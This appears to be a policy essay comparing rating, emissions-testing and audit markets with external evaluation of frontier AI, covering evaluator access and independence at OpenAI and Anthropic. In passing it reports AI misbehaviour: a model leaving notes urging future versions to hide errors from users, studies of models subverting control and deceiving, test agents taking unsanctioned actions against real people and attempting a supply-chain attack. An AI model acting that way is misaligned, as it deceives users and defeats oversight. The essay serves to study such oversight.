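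Insurers chose whether to ask S&P for a rating, and those that did were usually safer than others with the same grade from A.M. Best. A simple comparison of grades would therefore understate how strict S&P was. After correcting for this, Doherty and colleagues estimated that S&P's standards were 0.43 of a grade stricter than A.M. Best's.

A very safe insurer had good reason to pay for a stricter rating, because it could distinguish itself from weaker insurers with the same A.M. Best grade. Sellers of good products leave the monopoly certifier in Lizzeri's model for the same reason.

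In 1992, Best also made its scale finer by dividing its top grade, A+, into A++ and A+ and making a similar split lower down. Over the following years, insurers with the new A++ had an average estimated failure rate of 0.18%, compared with 0.27% for those with A+. Under the old scale, customers would have seen an A+ for both groups. Doherty and colleagues suggest that Best was responding to S&P, but accept that the timing alone does not prove it.

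The study shows more convincingly that S&P was strict than that it was accurate. An agency that marked every insurer down by one grade would look strict without having any new information. The comparison also depends on matching the two agencies' grades by their verbal descriptions, and the independent measure of risk missed 18% of the insurers that later failed. Doherty and colleagues warn that agencies with different standards can confuse readers unless they explain those standards. A second scale can make the information more accurate but harder to compare.

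#### Why the two markets differed

One difference between the two markets is the number of agencies already there. S&P gave insurers an alternative to a monopolist, while Fitch joined a market that already had two large agencies. A second agency may add information that a third does not, but two markets are too few to establish a rule.

Bond issuers and insurers also bought ratings for different reasons. Many investors are allowed to hold only bonds rated investment-grade, so a bond issuer may care mainly about reaching a required grade. No regulation required insurers to get an S&P rating. Those that bought one tended to be large and to sell complicated policies to businesses. These businesses' brokers often would not recommend an insurer with a Best rating below A−. The insurers wanted a rating that customers would believe, so a generous one would have been less useful to them.

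S&P was also an unusual newcomer because it already had a valuable reputation for rating bonds. More than 70% of the insurers that asked it for a rating belonged to groups whose debt it already rated. An unknown agency with no other business to protect might have chosen to be lenient. Gilmore (2025), in *Insurers and private credit*, reports a similar concern today that small agencies' ratings understate the risk of the private loans that insurers now hold.

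Becker and Milbourn tested how well ratings predicted defaults and yields, while Doherty and colleagues mostly studied how agencies set their grades. A rival could lead an agency both to publish finer grades and to spend less on getting them right, and the studies do not show which effect would be larger.

A private rating agency can also be stricter than a public regulator. Basten and Kartasheva (2025), in *Who monitors climate risk of financial institutions?*, find that A.M. Best assessed insurers' exposure to natural catastrophes more adequately than American regulators' capital standards did, and that it gave insurers a lasting incentive to manage that risk better. This is some evidence for having private evaluators alongside a regulator, but it concerns one well-established agency rather than several competing ones.

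### Exhaust tests in New York

In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emissions standards. Drivers who fail have to pay for repairs, so most want to pass even if their cars pollute too much. Garages usually also repair and service cars, and a grateful customer may bring them thousands of dollars in business. Some states organise testing differently. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts* reports that 27 states relied on multiple private firms, 11 ran their own test sites, one did both and one licensed a private monopoly.

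*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) covers 28,001,355 vehicle tests at 11,423 New York facilities. Facilities with more competitors in their local market passed a larger share of cars, and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Each additional competitor, up to the sixth, increased leniency, but by less than the one before.

Several results make it unlikely that more cars passed in some areas simply because the cars there were cleaner. In New York, cars built before 1996 had a tailpipe test, which a mechanic can manipulate by making a temporary adjustment or testing another car. From 2004, newer cars had a test that reads fault codes from the car's computer. Competition increased leniency significantly more for the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate. Leniency also rose only where neighbouring facilities could take customers away, and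 it rose less at facilities whose customers were unlikely to leave.

New facilities were more likely than established ones to respond to competition by being lenient. A new facility would normally attract customers with low prices, but the state restricted the price of a test, so an easy pass was one of the few things the facility could offer. Competition also reduced the number of strict facilities.

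Bennett and colleagues did not assign competitors to neighbourhoods at random, and they inferred leniency from pass rates because nobody had retested the cars. Their explanation is still more convincing than the alternatives, since differences between cars would not easily produce the whole pattern. Other studies they cite, from California, Mexico and New York, estimate that 20% to 50% of the cars that should fail the test pass it through fraud.

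The threat of punishment did not deter every inspector. Automotive Fleet (2011) reported that New York City authorities had arrested four inspectors accused of issuing more than 7,000 certificates for vehicles they had never tested. They found the alleged fraud through an undercover investigation. A motorist with an unearned certificate has no reason to complain, so a regulator that waits for complaints will miss most of this kind of cheating.

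### Assigning pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on how to correct these incentives comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there that could cause heavy pollution have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure the pollutants in its air and water.

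The existing rules barred an audit firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, limited each team to 15 factories a year, and let the regulator withdraw the licence of an auditor who filed false reports. The system still worked badly. Factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, but an honest audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors had evidently not taken all the measurements they reported.

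In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a reform on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put about half under new rules for two years and left the rest under the old system.

- **Assignment:** the researchers chose each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
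- **Payment:** a central pool paid auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of a proper audit and a small profit.
- **Back-checks:** engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Rewards for accuracy:** in the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

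Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at factories under the old rules. In that group, 29% of audits wrongly reported a pollutant as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because a factory that looked too clean might attract attention. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, to roughly 6%.

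In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that the same firms reported more truthfully when the factory neither chose nor paid them and someone might check their work. The improvement therefore did not come only from bringing in more honest auditors.

The researchers also measured pollution at factories in both groups about six months after the last audits. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest factories. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations, so these factories had the most to fear from an honest report. Better audits would probably have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had never acted on them.

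Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. They have some evidence that the accuracy payments helped, but it comes from comparing the two years rather than from random assignment. They also explain why the parts might depend on one another. A factory could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings. Back-checks would deter little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win clients. An auditor assigned at random might still skip measurements if the fee did not cover them.

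The study has other limits. Around 30% of the factories submitted no audit in a given year, although the proportion was similar in both groups. The experiment lasted only two years, and nobody knows whether factories and auditors would eventually have found a way round the rules. Cheating was also widespread in this market, so there was more room for improvement than there would be among mostly honest evaluators.

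This experiment is still the best evidence here about cause and effect, because factories were assigned to the two sets of rules at random. Dozens of audit firms competed for work under both systems, so the number of firms hardly explains the result. Auditor rotation and the threat of losing a licence, which people often propose for AI evaluators, were already in force when 29% of the audits were false.

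### Two auditors for one set of accounts

One firm usually audits a company's annual accounts. France requires companies that publish accounts for a whole group to appoint two. The two firms divide the work, review each other's part and sign a joint opinion, rather than each doing a full audit. Denmark had a similar requirement for listed companies until 2005.

Accounting researchers can rarely observe whether an audit was right, so they often measure "abnormal accruals", the part of reported profit that neither cash payments nor normal business explains. Large accruals that increase profit may be a sign of manipulation. Jere Francis, Chrystelle Richard and Ann Vanstraelen found in *Assessing France's Joint Audit Requirement* (2009) that French companies with one Big Four auditor (Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC) had fewer such accruals than companies with none, and those with two had the fewest.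 Every company in the comparison had two auditors, so the study compares different pairs and doesn't test whether two auditors are better than one. The differences may also arise partly because companies with cautious managers prefer large auditors.

Denmark, which stopped requiring joint audits, provides a more direct comparison. In *Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit* (2017), Cédric Lesage, Nicole Ratzinger-Sakel and Jaana Kettunen found that joint audits cost more, but found no clear difference in abnormal accruals. The effect of dropping the second auditor is harder to isolate because listed companies across the European Union also had to adopt international accounting standards in 2005. Abnormal accruals are also a crude measure and could easily miss an occasional fraud that a second auditor would have caught.

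Two auditors may also rely on each other. In *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (2014), Mingcherng Deng and colleagues model a joint audit by a large firm and a small one. Each firm pays for its own work, but both benefit from the evidence, so one may leave work to the other. The pair can end up with weaker evidence than the large firm would have gathered alone. Evaluators who sign a single report on an AI model could face the same temptation. Publishing separate reports makes it easier to judge each evaluator's work.

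Evidence on concentration in the audit market is mixed. Francis, Paul Michas and Scott Seavey compared 42 countries in *Does Audit Market Concentration Harm the Quality of Audited Earnings?* (2013). Where the Big Four together had a large share of the market, their clients' accounts were better, but accounts were worse where one or two of the four dominated the others. Nathan Newton, Dechun Wang and Michael Wilkins found in *Does a Lack of Choice Lead to Lower Quality?* (2013) that companies in US cities with more competition among auditors were more likely to have to correct their accounts later. These findings are correlations, and the studies measure quality differently, but they at least suggest that neither a dominant auditor nor a large number of competitors guarantees careful work.

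After the Enron scandal, the United States supervised auditors more closely but still let companies hire and pay them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the securities regulator also argued for compulsory rotation, without success. When they published the Gujarat study in 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

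### How AI evaluation compares

AI evaluation resembles each of these markets in some ways, but it has far fewer clients, and much of what its evaluators predict may never happen.

| Market | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays? | Is the truth later revealed? | How many clients? | Are evaluators liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bond ratings | The issuer, but S&P and Moody's rate nearly every bond anyway | The issuer | Yes, if it defaults, often years later | More than a thousand companies a year | Seldom; American courts have often treated ratings as opinions |
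| Insurer ratings | The insurer | The insurer | Yes, if it fails | More than a thousand insurers a year | Seldom, as with bonds |
| New York exhaust tests | The motorist | The motorist, at a restricted price | Only if somebody retests the car | Millions of motorists | Yes, including criminal charges |
| Gujarat audits, old rules | The factory | The factory | Only if somebody repeats the reading | Hundreds of factories | They can lose their licence |
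| Gujarat audits, new rules | The researchers, at random | A central pool | Yes, for the 20% of readings that engineers repeat | Hundreds of factories | They can lose their licence, and earned less for inaccuracy in the second year |
| Company accounts | The company | The company | Sometimes, after a correction, fraud or bankruptcy | Thousands of listed companies | Yes, through lawsuits, fines and bans |
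| Frontier AI evaluation | Usually the developer | Developers, donors or governments | Often for abilities that others can test, rarely for the risk of catastrophe | A handful of developers | Little settled law; loss of reputation is the main penalty |

The lesson from Gujarat applies best to tests that a second team can repeat. That team could rerun a random sample of an evaluator's hacking tasks on the same version of a model, or rescore a random sample of its transcripts. If the team checked 20% of the results, an evaluator who had falsified ten of them would have about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of having none of the ten checked. The developer would have to keep that exact version of the model available, because an update could change the results even if nobody had cheated.

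Payments for accuracy would be harder to copy in AI evaluation. In Gujarat, the auditors and the engineers who checked them used the same technology and standard procedures, so a large difference between their results was a good sign of a false report. Two honest AI evaluators can get widely different results because they use different harnesses, as ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra showed. A bonus for agreeing with the checker would encourage evaluators to use the checker's methods, including any that are wrong. Checkers could avoid this by repeating the evaluator's procedure to detect dishonesty and leaving disagreements about method to a separate study.

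New York's experience applies most clearly to a law that requires developers to get a safety certificate but lets them choose among many certifiers. Accenture may also face the same kind of pressure as a garage that wants to keep a repair customer, because it has other business with Anthropic. New York's two kinds of test suggest that evaluators will find it harder to be lenient if automatic records replace some of their discretion. This would require records that AI developers cannot alter.

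S&P's success with insurers gives some hope that a strict AI evaluator could attract clients. A careful developer might pay for a demanding evaluation that its less careful rivals would fail. This would work only if customers, insurers or investors rewarded the developer for passing, as business customers and brokers rewarded highly rated insurance companies. Companies can currently sell AI systems without an independent rating, so the commercial benefit of passing a difficult evaluation is probably small.

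The bond market's experience is harder to apply. Competition may have weakened standards at S&P and Moody's by reducing their future profits, but an evaluator funded by donors does not depend on such profits. The larger difference is in feedback. Becker and Milbourn had more than a decade of data on thousands of rated companies, but fewer than 200 defaults with which to judge the ratings. Stock analysts get feedback much faster because many of their forecasts are short-term. The investors who use their advice also pay them indirectly. Becker and Milbourn note that competition among analysts seems to have had positive effects. AI evaluators could get similar feedback by publishing specific short-term predictions, such as whether users will get round a new safeguard within three months. Forecasts about catastrophe would remain almost impossible to score.

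Commercial AI evaluators depend on so few developers that assignment and pooled payment would relieve them of more pressure than in a market with thousands of clients. The small number of developers would also make the reform harder to test, because randomly dividing a handful of them into two groups would not give a reliable comparison. A government could instead randomize individual evaluations, so that the same developer sometimes chose its evaluator and sometimes did not, and then use back-checks to compare the reports.

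## How evaluators compete for access inside AI companies

A common fund could pay an evaluator's staff, but it couldn't make a company admit them. METR takes no fees, yet much of its work depends on invitations from companies. METR's *Updates* lists seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's models, monitoring and risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. It lists three of OpenAI's, or four counting the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. If either company stopped cooperating, METR would lose a large share of what it studies.

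### What an evaluator can lose

The developer controls the unreleased models, the training records and the staff who can explain them. An evaluator without access to any of these has little new to publish, which makes it harder to attract donors and researchers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that refusing payment isn't enough to make an auditor independent, because an auditor that publishes an unfavourable report may still wonder whether its business will dry up.

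An evaluator that loses a fee can look for money elsewhere, but only OpenAI can provide access to OpenAI's unreleased models. Lost access is also harder to trace than a lost fee, because fees are recorded in accounts. A developer that doesn't invite an evaluator back can say that it had no suitable project, and outsiders will probably never hear about it.

Fees mainly put pressure on an evaluator to reach a favorable conclusion, while dependence on access can distort a study before it begins. An evaluator may propose a question that the company will find comfortable, or accept a narrow set of records because the alternative is none. The study can be distorted in this way even if every sentence in the resulting report is true.

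Access can bias the public record even when no evaluator softens its findings. Suppose a developer works with ten blunt evaluators and ten gentle ones, and after each round invites back 90% of the gentle ones and 60% of the blunt ones. After three rounds, about seven gentle evaluators and two blunt ones remain. If most evaluators with inside access then feel reassured, that is partly because the developer invited back more of the gentle ones.

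Adding evaluators can weaken each one's bargaining position with developers. A developer that wants a study of covert behaviour in its models has to accept most of the evaluator's terms if only one organisation can do the work. If five can, the developer can choose the one that asks for the fewest records, the shortest visit or the weakest right to publish. An evaluator is in a stronger position when several developers want its work, because it can turn one down and still work with the others.

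Developers have shown little sign so far of retaliating against METR. METR helped publish an embarrassing account of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring in October, but OpenAI still signed another agreement with it in November. METR also contradicted Anthropic's risk report while METR staff had access to Anthropic's systems. But METR is the best-known evaluator, so a developer that dropped it would attract far more attention than one that dropped a small, obscure evaluator.

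### When developers compete for credibility

Developers need evaluators too, because outsiders have little reason to believe a company's praise for its own safety work. When one developer gives evaluators access to its systems, its rivals look secretive by comparison. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. OpenAI particularly needed credibility that autumn. ITPro reports that California sued the company in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

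METR's terms at the two companies show how much access can vary. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff, but they were escorted on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions.

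In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on alignment. Anthropic can request redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR may describe the redactions and say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

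The same evaluator got much better terms from Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, about two months later. Rivalry may not explain the whole difference, because the OpenAI exercise was a pilot, and METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future ones. Critics could still compare OpenAI's later agreements with Anthropic's terms.

According to UA.News, Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR was the only evaluator in the highest tier in October. A tiered system can reward good work with better access, but it can also reward evaluators for being tactful toward the company. Evaluators in the lowest tier have the most to gain from promotion and the least freedom to publish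 criticism.

Six people may also be too few to use so much access well. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues that employee-level access brings an employee-level volume of documents. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks, but Krell points out that regulators send those banks whole teams and rotate the staff. Krell works for a security vendor and offers no evidence about METR's team, but the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did have to leave most of their reading to AI agents.

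Competition for credibility probably works best on things outsiders notice, such as the number of evaluators and how famous they are, because few customers will compare redaction clauses. Rivalry also gives developers a reason to restrict access, because they fear embedded staff could take proprietary information to competitors. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator with several clients might pass on such knowledge unintentionally. Companies may therefore be most nervous about admitting the evaluator best placed to compare them.

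### What each kind of access can establish

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: what an evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells it, and how much time it has for testing. An evaluator with access to only the public product is severely limited. Safeguards may hide what the model can do, request limits may prevent enough runs for reliable statistics, and any danger has already reached the public.

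"Black-box" access before release removes the last problem. The evaluator still sees only inputs and outputs, but the developer can provide a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests and switch off the filters around it, which helps the evaluator estimate the most the model could do. If the evaluator can also read the model's written reasoning, it can better tell refusal from inability. "Grey-box" access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, which can make measurements less noisy. With "white-box" access, evaluators can examine all of the model's internal activity and train it further.

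Evaluators who can see company records and interview staff can answer questions that they couldn't answer by testing the model alone. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions an OpenAI finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors from users. An outsider testing the public model might discover that it hides errors, but checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) could show when it started. The training data and rewards could show whether training encouraged it, and records of internal use could show how often it happened in real work. Interviews could establish whether anybody at the company had noticed and what they did about it.

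*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) based on access, time and methods. A higher level means a reader can be more confident in the auditor's conclusion, whether it is good or bad for the developer.

| Level | Typical length | Main access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box use of several versions; some documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
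| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box use; samples of training logs; records of decisions; interviews across departments | Negligence; selective use of favourable results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box use of all models; training data; relevant internal messages; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
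| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new ways of evading inspection | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

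The role of additional auditors changes with the level. A single organisation can do an AAL-1 audit. AAL-3 requires several accredited auditors and assumes that at least one is honest and competent, so the others protect readers against a bad one. AAL-4 adds independently selected teams with "no shared dependencies", which should keep the correlation between their errors low. On this view, readers need several evaluators most when they suspect that a developer or an auditor might deceive them. When a developer cooperates in good faith, giving one evaluator deeper access may add more than bringing in a second with the same shallow access.

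### OpenAI's four agreements

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders test its models before release. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* says that outside teams used their own methods to study GPT-5's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory experiments and attack computer systems. The agreements of 16 November 2026 also cover training and the models' use inside the company. OpenAI offered assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

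| Assessor | Question | Access | Duration | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models try to subvert the mechanisms that control them, and would anyone be able to tell? | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, code, training data and rewards, flagged behaviour | Four months | Approved staff chosen by OpenAI; Apollo may suggest others | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential material, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
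| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training, and how can OpenAI correct it? | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software | Unclear | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Will publish findings as the work proceeds |
| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce misbehaviour that its tests and monitors missed? | Checkpoints, records from training and tests, monitoring records | Tied to that run; a second study of monitoring is planned | Unclear | OpenAI promises reports; detailed terms unclear |
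| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour? | Approved models and safety documents | Six weeks | Approved researchers | OpenAI promises reports; detailed terms unclear |

Apollo will assess four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. None of the other three organisations has the same assignment, but their work could bear on some of these claims.

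Apollo and METR come closest to checking each other's work. METR will search one training run for misbehaviour, and Apollo will examine whether training encouraged subversion. If Apollo's selection includes the same run and METR finds that it rewarded a model for working covertly against instructions, Apollo could hardly conclude that training was harmless without explaining why the findings differ. Their work on detection could also overlap, though Apollo will examine whether the relevant reasoning is visible and METR plans to study whether the monitoring works.

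Transluce's findings could weaken or strengthen Apollo's without replicating them. If OpenAI's tests turn out to be poor at detecting deception, a clean result on those tests is weaker evidence that a model would not subvert its controls. Apollo would then have to rely more on its own tests.

Goodfire could offer the most valuable comparison, because it will examine models' internal workings, while METR looks mainly at what models do and write. If both studied the same run, Goodfire might find signs of deception that never appeared in the transcripts. But Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

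No two assessors have therefore agreed to test the same claim about the same model, which may be a reasonable way to begin. Suppose each assessor catches 70% of the dangers it looks for, and their misses are independent. A second assessor would catch another 21% of the dangers on a question already examined, but 70% on a new question. It would therefore catch more by repeating the first question only if danger is more than about 3.3 times as likely there. With one assessor per question, however, readers can't find out how often an assessor misses something. OpenAI could learn this fairly cheaply by having METR also test one of Apollo's four claims, using the same records.

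### The promise of "employee-like access"

In September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the November agreements fell far short of this promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow remits and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages.

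Restrictions on talking with employees matter because an outsider doesn't know which questions to ask. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. An employee with bad news may prefer to keep quiet, and Apollo can't publish what it hears from staff without confirmation.

Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve the members of an assessor's team. OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. METR had proposed in October that outsiders studying unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that its agreement with METR was narrower than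 METR's proposal.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's frontier assurance work, replied that assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to current safety claims. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and OpenAI has a process for providing statements about what they learn informally.

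This answers the criticism that the access is shallow better than it answers the criticism that OpenAI broke a promise. The access includes records of rewards and unreleased checkpoints, which is far more than evaluators usually see. But Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, whereas an employee can follow a surprising result into another project or ask a colleague about it. Mowshowitz likes all four choices of assessor, but notes that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord without mentioning Altman's earlier pledge. He hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access.

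How much the restrictions matter depends on what the evaluator is investigating. Transluce may need only the tests, the models and a few people who understand them. Apollo's claim about internal use is harder to check from a selected set of records, because the first sign of strange behaviour might be a message from one puzzled engineer to another.

### The October dismissals

OpenAI's staff already had reason to be careful with evaluators. On 8 October, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang published a letter to the company's safety leadership, a week after OpenAI fired them as safety researchers. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The letter urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor models, and support open discussion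 between its safety researchers and external ones.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that he was told he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, but was given no details and nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang thought the dismissals were a warning to remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

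OpenAI rejected this account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and it referred to a breach of trust beyond what the letter mentioned. It also said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns, that many of its researchers worked productively with outside organisations, and that it agreed with the letter about preserving the ability to monitor models. It did not give details of the breach publicly because it generally keeps employment matters private.

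Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared. The accounts conflict less than they seem to, since a researcher could have told METR something that he considered part of his job but OpenAI considered confidential. If the rules were that unclear, evaluators would have reason to worry even if OpenAI acted in good faith.

ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reports the letter's claim that communications about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak freely. Balesni described colleagues who feared that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outside groups. These reports come from people in dispute with OpenAI, but such fear would reduce what any evaluator learns from interviews, however many evaluators there are. A written rule on what staff may tell an embedded evaluator would protect the staff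 and the company's secrets.

Korbak also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed the new agreement with METR less than six weeks later, although it offered less than METR had asked for.

### Agreeing on minimum terms

Evaluators can avoid undercutting one another if they all insist on the same minimum terms. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access for evaluators to assess the characteristics they are studying. Charnock and colleagues expect such standards to save time in negotiations, but note that AEF-1 doesn't specify which kind of access each question requires. Two parties could follow it and still disagree about whether a study of deception needs access to a model's internals.

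METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters. This makes it easier to see when a developer offers less, but it doesn't oblige any developer to agree, and SecureBio still had only four days with Astra.

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, one of the first applications of AEF-1, covered four companies and combined private reports with a public one. The companies had no editorial control, so they could not make METR call a risk small. But METR needed their approval to publish non-public evidence, so a company could withhold facts that readers would need to judge whether METR was right. Covering four companies together made the assessments easier to compare, but a mistake in METR's approach could have affected all four.

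The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 sets out five conditions: independence, a range of viewpoints, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access. Under the transparency condition, evaluators should be able to communicate directly with a company's board, and redactions should be limited in time and purpose. Protection from retaliation covers both hostile lawsuits and the loss of funding after an unflattering report. METR's arrangement with Anthropic and Apollo's with OpenAI each meet some of the conditions better than others.

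| Condition in the open letter | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent of developers and keep editorial control | No fees; free use of models; social ties to staff | Can publish its own conclusions; has investors and sells monitoring products |
| Several evaluators cover a range of risks and may explain how they differ | The only evaluator in the top tier in October | One of four, mostly with separate questions |
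| Methods, findings and terms are public | Can publish without approval and dispute redactions | Can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
| Evaluators are safe from retaliation | Donors provide its income; Anthropic still controls access | OpenAI may not redact a finding merely for being unfavourable, but controls access |
| Access equals that of highly privileged employees | Roughly comparable to Anthropic's own risk teams | Limited to agreed claims, models, periods and staff |

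The second condition, which also covers disagreements with the company's own employees, matters most for readers who want to use several evaluators to check one another. A developer would have to give at least two evaluators the same question and let them discuss confidential evidence. If separate secrecy agreements prevented that discussion, the evaluators might learn that they disagree but be unable to find out why.

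Publishing evaluators' disagreements could also protect a blunt evaluator. A developer can portray one critical report as an outlier and quietly invite another evaluator next time. That is harder if two other organisations have said publicly which parts of the criticism they share.

Evaluators who talk before recording their own conclusions may influence each other, and a small one may defer to METR. Each could avoid this by recording its conclusions before seeing anyone else's, then publishing both the original conclusions and any changes. Readers would learn where evaluators agreed independently, where one persuaded another, and which disagreements remained after they had all seen the same evidence.

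## When evaluators belong to different countries

METR and Transluce are American organisations that need access to the same few companies, so a change in American policy could affect both at once. A government institute abroad answers to different ministers, works under different laws and may know things its foreign counterparts don't. It may also want its own country's companies to look good.

### What a second government adds and costs

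A government can call on people a private evaluator couldn't hire. When the American and British AI Safety Institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, specialists from the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency read records of the model's hacking attempts (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

An evaluator in another country may also test in another language. In December 2025 the American institute CAISSI, then called CAISI, reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model agreed with about 26% of a set of Chinese Communist Party talking points when the testers asked in Chinese, but with only 7% when they asked in English. An institute that tested only in English would have found the model relatively uncensored.

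Legal powers differ too. Britain's institute depends on voluntary agreements with developers, while the European Union can demand information and impose fines. Having evaluators in more than one country also offers some protection if one government loses interest. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, but the British institute, now the AI Security Institute, has not. In late September it published a study of GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks, and in October it published at least five more pieces. The protection is incomplete, because American companies could stop cooperating with a foreign institute whenever they or their government wished.

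Each extra institute uses some of the short time before a release, and developers have to set up access and explain their systems again for it. Testing can also be dangerous. During a routine hacking evaluation in 2026, AI agents at the British institute took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and the institute later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack. If more institutes run such tests, there are more places from which an agent might escape.

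Developers may also favour the country with the weakest requirements. This matters most for open-weight models, because once a developer publishes a model's files in a lenient country, a stricter country can do little to keep them out. A drug company, by contrast, needs permission in each country where it wants to sell, so one strict regulator can at least protect its own population.

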